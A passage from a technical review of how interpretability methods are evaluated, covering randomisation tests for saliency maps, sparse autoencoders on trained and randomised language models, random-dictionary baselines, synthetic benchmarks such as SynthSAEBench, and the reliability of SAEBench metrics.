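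Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but about 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Its stability may reflect how networks handle such images more than it reflects the maps. The baselines that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. Picard and colleagues designed a baseline that does better on both counts. They search for an image that leaves the network's last layer with no input, but this has to be done separately for each network.

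Binder and colleagues used blurred patches for occlusion and acknowledge that other baselines would give different measurements. A different baseline might shrink or reverse guided backpropagation's advantage, so their result doesn't establish for which methods the randomisation test is wrong.

Sarpong and Commey compare saliency methods by the axioms they satisfy, such as completeness. Completeness requires a map's values to add up to the difference between the network's scores for the image and for a reference image. Integrated gradients satisfies this for a random network as well as a trained one, so completeness cannot replace a test of whether the map reflects training.

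### A weather model

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, applied the randomisation test to Aurora, a large weather-forecasting network. They used four methods to map which regions influenced a forecast, with three forecast targets and five random seeds. After they randomised the whole network, three of the methods gave nearly constant maps in all 15 runs, and plain gradients did so in 10. The remaining variation averaged less than a thousandth of the original. They treat passing the test as necessary for a trustworthy map but not as proof of scientific validity.

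That caution is justified, and passing may also be easier than it looks. A randomised network can become almost insensitive to its input, and any map scaled by that sensitivity will then fade. An edge detector multiplied by the size of the network's response would pass too. The entropy-based test could give the opposite result, because a perfectly constant map has zero entropy and would get −1, the worst possible score.

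### Testing the similarity measure

A measure of map similarity is itself a metric, so researchers can check it on known cases before using it to judge a method. Multiplying one image by two sets of noise shows what score to expect when two maps share only the image. Networks trained on the same data from different random seeds show how much maps vary when the networks have learned roughly the same thing. Low SSIM alone is not enough to rank methods, because a fake method that outputs noise could then rank highest. Pairs like the espresso and the baboon are the most demanding check, because the researcher knows which half of the map should fade after training and can see whether the measure detects the change.

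## Sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised language models

Heap and colleagues compared the scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fitted to trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models. They compared scores because SAE latents can't be compared directly, as two saliency maps of the same photograph can. Each network needs its own SAE, and the latents in one SAE have no set counterparts in another.

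In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, they concluded that SAEs may give limited insight into what a network has learned. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, they reported the same central result but attributed it to the metrics, and acknowledged that SAEs may still find learned features.

### The experiment

The study used five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each had five versions: the trained network, the three randomised networks described earlier, and the control with a fresh random embedding for every token (a word or part of a word).

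Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each layer they studied (every fourth layer in the largest model). Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, or more than 260,000 for the largest model. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each token (here, 32) and set the rest to zero. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text.

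They then scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, wrote a description of each latent and then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in each passage activate that latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve for those judgements, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The method is popular partly because it is cheap. EleutherAI, the research group behind the software, estimates that interpreting 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

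### Similar scores from very different networks

The ROC curves for trained and randomised networks were close together, while the control stayed near chance. The detection version of the score gave similar results. An appendix lists individual scores for 16 latents from each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The table below shows their averages. The last two columns show token entropy, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent.

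| Version of the 6.9-billion-weight model | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| At initialisation | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Redrawn weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Redrawn weights and embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
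| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Across all layers, the trained network averages 0.85 and the randomised ones 0.84 to 0.87. An average of 16 latents has a standard error of about 0.03, so a small difference could easily go undetected. The curves use many more latents, but the case for similarity still rests on how close they look rather than on an equivalence test.

In the later layers, the trained network scores lower than all three randomised ones. Eight latents per cell are too few to be sure of the size of the gap, but Heap and colleagues also saw the trained network's curves get worse in the later layers of this model. Someone relying on this score alone might conclude that a randomised network's later layers are easier to interpret than a trained network's.

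Two other metrics, explained variance and cosine similarity, measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original vector. The randomised networks generally scored closer to the trained network than to the control on both metrics, and the control often scored far lower. Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise has the least structure of any input with the same mean and variance, and so is the hardest to reconstruct from a few directions.

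Recovered loss is the metric that Heap and colleagues consider meaningful only for a trained network, and its formula shows why. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's usual prediction error, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations and $H_0$ the error when zeros replace them, then

$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

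This score works for a trained network, where replacing the activations with zeros does much more damage than replacing them with a good reconstruction. A random network predicts badly whatever its activations are, so the score's denominator, the error with zeros minus the usual error, can be close to zero. Suppose the usual error is 11.0 and the error with zeros is 10.9. A reconstruction with an error of 10.8 then scores −1, and one with an error of 11.1 scores 2, although all four errors are about equally bad.

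The main results held when Heap and colleagues changed the dictionary size and the number of active latents, and when they used ten times as much training text. One of these checks was also a known-groups test. For the one-billion-weight model, they trained a deliberately crude SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. Explained variance and recovered loss clearly separated it from the standard SAE, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. Those scores did fall sharply in the later layers when an SAE was trained on only a million tokens, so they can detect some faults.

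### Counting the tokens behind a latent

A latent that responds only to the word "vegetables" is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues suspected that random networks mostly produced latents of this kind, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its most strongly activating passages, the entropy is

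$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

It is zero for a latent that responds to one token and rises as the activity spreads over more of them.

Entropy increased with depth in the trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised networks. From layer 16 onwards, the two groups in the printed sample do not overlap. The lowest entropy among the eight trained latents is 0.41, and the highest among the 24 randomised ones is 0.16. All eight trained latents come from a single network, so they count as one experimental unit, but the plots for the other model sizes broadly agree.

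Entropy can't replace the fuzzing score, because a latent that responds to tokens at random will respond to many of them, which gives the control high entropy as well. The two measures are more informative together. In the randomised networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Some latents in the trained network responded to many tokens but still had accurate descriptions. One in layer 20, for example, responds to parts of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie, with an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90.

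Six of the 16 trained latents in the sample have an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.75. None of the 48 randomised latents or the 16 control latents exceeds both cut-offs. These cut-offs suit this sample, so a researcher would have to test them on other networks before relying on them.

### Why a random network has latents worth describing

Text is sparse before a network processes it, because each position holds one token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The embedding step can be written as $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the token embeddings and $z$ is all zeros except for a 1 marking the token. The vocabulary has far more tokens than $x$ has dimensions, so the embeddings can't all be orthogonal. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and SAEs are designed to undo it.

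Multiplying by a random matrix doesn't destroy the arrangement. If the input also contains some noise $\varepsilon$, then

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse list $z$ the same. An SAE trained on $Wx$ may therefore find the same latents as one trained on $x$. Real transformers also contain non-linear steps, but their skip connections carry each token's vector past every block, so the token's identity can survive to the last layers. In layer 28 of the network with redrawn weights and trained embeddings, one latent responds to the ampersand and has a perfect fuzzing score.

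Random layers might also add sparsity, and Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They generated vectors from 512 known features represented in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs recovered these features almost perfectly when the dictionary was large enough and the penalty on activity was neither too weak nor too strong. The researchers then passed the vectors, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a small random network with one hidden layer.

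The true features behind the random network's outputs are unknown, so the experiment used an indirect measure, how sparse an SAE could be for a given explained variance. The SAEs could be much sparser on the structured data than on the noise before the data passed through the random network, but the difference was small afterwards. Random layers thus seem to make even noise look fairly sparse. The results were similar for GloVe word vectors, although that experiment used a single random seed. An SAE could represent both the word vectors and the matching noise more sparsely after they had passed through a random network.

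Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved structure or added sparsity matters more in Pythia. For auto-interpretability, preserved structure seems the better explanation, because a sparse pattern can be described only if it corresponds to something in the text. Added sparsity could still raise explained variance. The control also supports this explanation of auto-interpretability, since its fuzzing score fell to chance once tokens had no consistent vectors. This evidence is indirect because the control's layers were trained.

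### A one-layer model on which the random network scored higher

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a random language model before Heap and colleagues did. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they studied a one-layer transformer and made a randomised copy by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix. They judged the latents of both networks in three ways, which gave conflicting results.

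The automatic score was a version of simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude predicted the activity. The *randomised* network had the higher median score.

One of the researchers rated latents without knowing which network they came from, and rated those from the trained network higher. In a second automatic test, Claude used each latent's description to predict which tokens the latent made the network more likely to produce next. Its median accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained network and 50 per cent, which is chance, for the randomised one.

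Bricken and colleagues traced the conflict to latents that respond to a single token. The randomised network had more of them, and they were purer, responding to the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher, and the randomised network's scored about as badly as individual neurons. Averaging over all latents can hide this difference. In an invented example, 20 per cent of a trained network's latents are single-token latents that score 0.8, and the rest score 0.5. In a randomised network, 60 per cent are single-token latents that score 0.9, and the rest score 0.2. The randomised network has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.56, even though its remaining latents score much lower than the trained network's.

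The next-token test separated the networks because the SAE learned only from activations and had no information about how the rest of the network used them. If a description of when a latent is active also predicts its effect on the output, that agreement must come from the network. The contrast is fairly easy, however, because shuffling the weights removes any sensible connection between a latent and the output. The randomised network was therefore almost bound to score at chance.

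The one-layer model also shows why low token entropy is weak evidence that a latent is trivial. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. One such latent is active in mathematical writing and promotes words like "denominator". Its entropy would be close to zero if it responded only to "the", even though its activation also depends on the context.

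### Chess and Othello, where the answer is not in the text

The clearest separation comes from networks that play board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models, one that had learned to predict moves from 16 million chess games and one from 20 million Othello games. The input was only a list of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the models' activations.

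This gave the researchers a list of things a good SAE ought to find, such as "there is a knight on F3", which they used to define two metrics. *Coverage* measures how well the best latent for each item on the list detects it, averaged over all the items. *Board reconstruction* first selects latents that are right at least 95 per cent of the time about some piece on some square, then measures how much of the board they recover in new games. Both use the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected.

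| Source | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the SAEs' success depends on structure the networks learned. The design supports this, because a random network can pass on the identity of the latest move, but locating every piece requires tracking the whole game. The contrast between trained and random networks would have been much weaker if the input had contained a picture of the board.

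The SAE may contribute little to the random network's coverage of 0.27 in Othello. If a property holds in 16 per cent of positions, a latent that is always active gets an F1 score of 0.28 for it. Reconstruction excludes such latents by requiring 95 per cent precision, which may be why it separates the networks so much better.

Coverage and reconstruction also passed a less extreme test. Karvonen and colleagues expected dictionaries with 8,192 latents to do better than ones with 4,096. The larger dictionaries did score higher on both metrics, but the two sizes scored about the same on older metrics, including recovered loss. The study's results show that SAEs on trained and random networks can differ enormously when researchers know what to look for. They don't contradict the findings of Heap and colleagues, who used different metrics. Nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in ordinary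 language, and the board-game list reflects what the researchers thought was worth finding.

### Whether the score is to blame

People who replied to Heap and colleagues mostly accepted the results but disputed what they meant. In an online discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter argued that random networks still have single-token latents and that these are the easiest to describe. Another blamed the evaluation method and was confident that closer inspection would show the latents of random networks to be much worse. A third was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model.

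On this view the fuzzing score is correct. A latent in layer 24 of a network with entirely redrawn weights responds to "vegetables", and its description, which names that word, scores 0.96. It would only be wrong to infer from the score that the network had learned something about vegetables.

I think this objection is mostly right, and Heap and colleagues now say something close to it. But it doesn't fully vindicate the score, because some of the descriptions that scored well don't seem to fit their latents. In one randomised network, all five passages printed for a latent contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Its description, "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.95. In the network at initialisation, a latent responds to "Sant", as in Santorini, but its description is about past-tense verbs and scored 0.92. These latents may also respond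 to other words that do fit. If they don't, Llama must have found the right passages without much help from the description, perhaps because the same letters were marked each time.

Researchers use average scores to choose between SAEs, and single-token latents raise the average. Even if every score is accurate, choosing the SAE with the highest average could therefore favour the one that reveals least about the network's learned computation. Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem: freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values barely lowered its auto-interpretability score. Reporting single-token latents separately, as Bricken and colleagues did, would make the average much harder to inflate this way. Doing so requires no new measurements, because the passages used to write the descriptions already show which tokens activate each latent.

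## Sparse-autoencoder scores checked against random dictionaries and known features

When SAEs score equally well on a trained and a randomised language model, the result is hard to interpret, because the SAEs may be correctly describing structure that both networks contain. Another kind of known-groups test avoids this problem by keeping the network the same and randomising part of the SAE. If a partly random dictionary scores as well as a trained one on the same activations, the network can't explain the tie. Researchers can also build artificial activations from features they choose, so they know what a perfect SAE would find.

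### Freezing part of an autoencoder

An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder determines which latents are active on a token and how strongly. The decoder stores the direction that each latent contributes to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that had random parts:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
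- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value can't fall below 0.8.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Two of the metrics were explained variance and an auto-interpretability score, measured as detection accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. The third, sparse probing, selects the one latent whose activity best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures the accuracy of a probe that uses only that latent. The fourth, causal editing, changes the values of some of the latents active on "Paris" to their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still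 giving French as the city's language. The score averages the success rates for changing the country and preserving the language.

The random baselines score about the same as trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for random, 0.90 for trained), probing (0.69 and 0.72) and editing (0.73 and 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics cannot be used to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

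The three scores come from two different baselines. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The table below shows each baseline separately. It covers BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch of tokens.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
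| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance matched to real activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Even the decoder that scored 0.69 on probing contains some information about the network, because its random directions have the same covariance as the real activations.

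### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine of 0.8 allows more movement than it may seem to. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

which has a cosine of 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $u$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.02. Nearly every feature is therefore almost at right angles to a given starting direction, and the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it.

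Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is less than one in $10^{315}$. This rules out any latent pointing exactly at the feature, but many latents could still point substantially towards it.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary SAE train. A tenth of the way through, its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values, but explained variance had reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. They take this as a sign that SAEs reconstruct well without finding new directions. But it also means that the soft-frozen decoder resembles an SAE whose training stopped early, so its doing nearly as well as a fully trained SAE is less surprising.

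With the tighter limits, the table compares SAEs by how far their directions can move. Explained variance falls each time the limit tightens. The editing score falls only slightly until the directions cannot move at all, when it drops from 0.68 to 0.56. Even the strictest soft limit, which allows a cosine of up to 0.31 with a new direction, keeps about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over the frozen decoder. Probing scores don't follow this order, since the fully frozen decoder beats all three soft-frozen ones.

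The fully frozen versions do clearly worse than the trained SAEs on several metrics. Among JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, the two frozen versions explain 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained one. On editing, the BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.57 to 0.62 across the less sparse settings, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE.

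Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds for each version. The trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Of the 19 comparisons without a significant difference, 10 involved the soft-frozen decoder, which accounted for only 12 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

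On Llama-3-8B, the SAEs nearly tied on editing mostly because editing barely worked with any of them. The trained SAEs scored only about 0.53. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, the average of full marks for preserving facts and none for changing them. One frozen decoder scored 0.485 even though it had failed completely, explaining none of the variance and giving a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5.

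### The part that two of the metrics ignore

The auto-interpretability and sparse-probing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so there was little reason to expect these two scores to fall sharply. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of them.

The auto-interpretability score falls when the encoder is frozen. Only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7, whereas the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Some random latents are still easy to describe, so judging an SAE by its best examples can be misleading.

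The probing results are less reassuring, because the frozen encoder's accuracy of 0.64 is about 60 per cent of the way from chance to the trained SAE's 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size explains this, since a few of tens of thousands of random latents will correlate with almost any property. This is their most convincing result, because the metric uses the part of the SAE that is random. It suggests that a probing score should always appear beside the score of a random encoder of the same size.

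### High explained variance without the right features

Freezing an SAE makes it worse by an unknown amount. To measure quality directly, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, the true features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents, and looked for latents whose cosine similarity to a true feature was above 0.8.

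When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features, so it was possible to recover them.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of SAE then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. Explained variance therefore did not show that TopK had recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

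Nearly all the features that the SAEs recovered were common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the activity while missing most of the features. This matters if researchers want to use an SAE to find a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is about to deceive someone.

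TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK SAEs again came close to trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the simplified data favoured TopK.

### A larger artificial test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard test of this kind with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The software creates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with some correlation between features, and makes a feature active if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common and most of them rare.
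2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at once.
3. It gives each active feature a random strength, which also depends on the strength of its parent.
4. It adds everything up, $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, where $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if inactive) and $b$ is a constant.

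On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the features. The first, called MCC, pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i| ,$$

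where $w_j$ is the latent's direction. The second treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculates its F1 score. An SAE needs both, since a latent can point in the right direction but be active at the wrong times.

The Matryoshka SAE, in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activations on their own, had the highest F1 score of the five SAE types, at about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture.

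Explained variance did not identify the SAEs that best recovered the known features. It was highest for matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit whatever the previous ones left over, but whose recovery scores were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. They infer that matching pursuit was using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction.

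These rankings may not hold under other training settings. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on the same benchmark with 20 active latents, the four ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, with Matryoshka last on both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had changed how they trained Matryoshka SAEs to reduce the number of unused latents, which may explain some of the disagreement. The recovery scores also differ slightly. A researcher who needs SAEs of known quality should measure each one's recovery rather than infer it from the architecture.

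How realistic the data are also matters. In SynthSAEBench, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have about the same overlap if it represented a billion features. The average is about 0.36 for the random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, so their test is probably harsher than real activations in this respect. Like SAEs, both tests assume that features are straight directions that add together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, reasoning that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

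### How much the standard scores vary

SAEBench is the most widely used collection of SAE metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested six of its metrics, including auto-interpretability, causal editing and two versions of sparse probing. The original version of probing uses 5 datasets, and the newer one, sae-probes, uses 113.

The other two metrics remove latents and measure the effect on probes. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained to recognise doctors on data in which every doctor is a man. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a probe for each of several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the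 others'.

Chanin first ran every metric five times on a single published SAE, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the results is noise from the metric itself. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two SAEs, each scored once, has to exceed

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before it is significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
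|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With ten latents removed, the usual setting, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The smallest reliable difference between two scores is then about 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

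For the frozen baselines, Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents once for each SAE. When Chanin used 200 latents instead of the usual 1,000, the standard deviation of the auto-interpretability score was about 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference would be about 0.04. A single comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 is therefore too noisy to show whether the scores really differ. The 0.04 threshold also doesn't account for variation from retraining the SAE.

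### Scores during training

Chanin then trained four SAEs of two types on 1.5 billion tokens of text and scored each at 27 points during training. Most metrics improved as training continued, but TPP with 50 or more latents removed fell for all four SAEs. SCR at its usual setting fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone who trusted these scores would conclude that the SAEs were getting worse.

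SCR and TPP fell during training while the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations kept improving and the other quality metrics mostly rose. A sound metric can fall during training, but the simplest explanation here is that SCR and TPP were affected by something besides quality.

In a harder test, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds, that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Counting each setting of a metric as a separate score, only seven of 34 scores varied enough between versions to clearly exceed the noise. Four of those were basic measures of the SAE, such as its reconstruction error. The others were two settings of sae-probes and one of causal editing. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, a different version scored best for each seed.

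The true order of quality here is unknown, so a metric that finds no difference may be right. But the test does show that a researcher who trains each version once could easily conclude that one is better when another seed would reverse the result. Researchers proposing an improvement often compare SAEs as similar as these.

### Comparison with known features

Chanin checked the scores from three of the metrics against the truth, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. One artificial version of a task, for instance, is to determine whether a particular feature is active. Chanin could not check auto-interpretability or causal editing this way because they need real language.

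The negative controls used features outside the 4,096 most common. An SAE with 4,096 latents probably doesn't represent such rare features, so its performance on them should be unrelated to its quality. The table gives rank correlations with MCC, one of the two recovery scores.

| Metric | Correlation, common features | Correlation, negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
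| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | not possible |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | not possible |

Sparse probing does best. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tracks SAE quality more closely on features the SAEs were not expected to represent than on features they were. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the rare features occurred together too seldom to build a control. Even without one, the results count against SCR because its relationship with SAE quality changes sign, and better SAEs tend to get lower scores when 500 latents are removed.

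Chanin counted a metric as successful if it agreed with either recovery score, which is generous. The correlation between sparse probing with 16 latents and F1 is −0.22. Probing accuracy also saturates, so it can identify a bad SAE but can't distinguish between two decent ones. With 16 latents and a single common feature to detect, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

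The results of the negative controls depend on how the data were made. When Chanin made features more frequent, the correlation for probing on the control features rose from 0.23 to 0.73, perhaps because the rare features could then be inferred from other latents. The correlation for SCR ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the data, which Chanin considers too large a swing to be noise. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation based on five items is very imprecise.

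### A perfect autoencoder that scored below trained ones

In the clearest failure, SCR at its usual setting ranked an oracle SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built this oracle with directions that were exactly the first 4,096 features and latents that were active exactly when those features were, so both recovery scores were 1 by construction.

Chanin doesn't explain the result, but it may come from the number of latents SCR removes. The oracle stores an unwanted attribute in one or two latents, while SCR always removes ten. The remaining eight or nine represent other features, and removing them could damage the probe. A worse SAE that spreads the attribute over ten latents would lose fewer unrelated features. If so, the damage would grow as SCR removes more latents, which fits the negative correlations at higher settings.

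### Autoencoders spoiled on purpose

Chanin also made two damaged versions of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The first had a shuffled decoder, so each latent was active at the right times but contributed another latent's direction. The second had random values for all its weights and a threshold adjusted to keep the same number of latents active.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
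|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three metrics don't use the decoder, so they give the shuffled SAE the same score as the original. This is correct for a metric of how well descriptions fit latents, since the latents are active on exactly the same text as before. But it is a serious gap in a metric of overall SAE quality, because every direction in the shuffled dictionary belongs to the wrong latent. Ignoring the decoder also explains much of why SAEs with frozen decoders did so well on probing and interpretability.

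The scores for random weights give a baseline for judging other results. An SAE that has learned nothing reaches an accuracy of 0.744 on sparse probing, which might look respectable in a paper. Its margin over guessing is about two thirds of the original SAE's, similar to the result for Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder.

Causal editing and SCR scores both collapse when the decoder is wrong. Chanin says the same of TPP, but its score for the original SAE had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so a drop of 0.042 is weaker evidence. Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric and advises against SCR and TPP, but sae-probes would miss a shuffled decoder entirely, while SCR would detect it. A researcher could use sae-probes together with causal editing, which detected both kinds of damage and had little noise in its main score.

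### Detecting fine-tuning with a random dictionary

Researchers also use SAEs to study how further training changes a model. The model differs before and after training, and comparison with a random dictionary can show whether the trained one helped detect the difference. In October 2026, Chen, Le and colleagues included this control in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, a study of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning on 900 examples of how to call software functions.

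They ran both models on 500 texts and recorded which pairs of latents, one from layer 14 and one from layer 22, were active together. They built a graph for each model from its 10,000 strongest connections and compared the graphs using the Jaccard index of their connections.

To gauge the effect of fine-tuning, the study compared six versions of the model trained by reinforcement learning, pair by pair, and expressed the effect in standard deviations from the average of those 15 comparisons. It then repeated the analysis with a dictionary of the same size and sparsity made of random directions.

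| | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between the six runs | 0.963 | 0.880 |
| Similarity before and after fine-tuning | 0.937 | 0.840 |
| Distance from the average, in standard deviations | −15.9 | −16.4 |

The random dictionary detected fine-tuning as clearly as the trained one did, so the separation did not depend on the features the SAE had learned. This is probably because fine-tuning shifts the activations enough to change which latents are active in almost any large dictionary. With both dictionaries, one of the reinforcement-learning runs was no further from the original model than the six runs typically were from one another.

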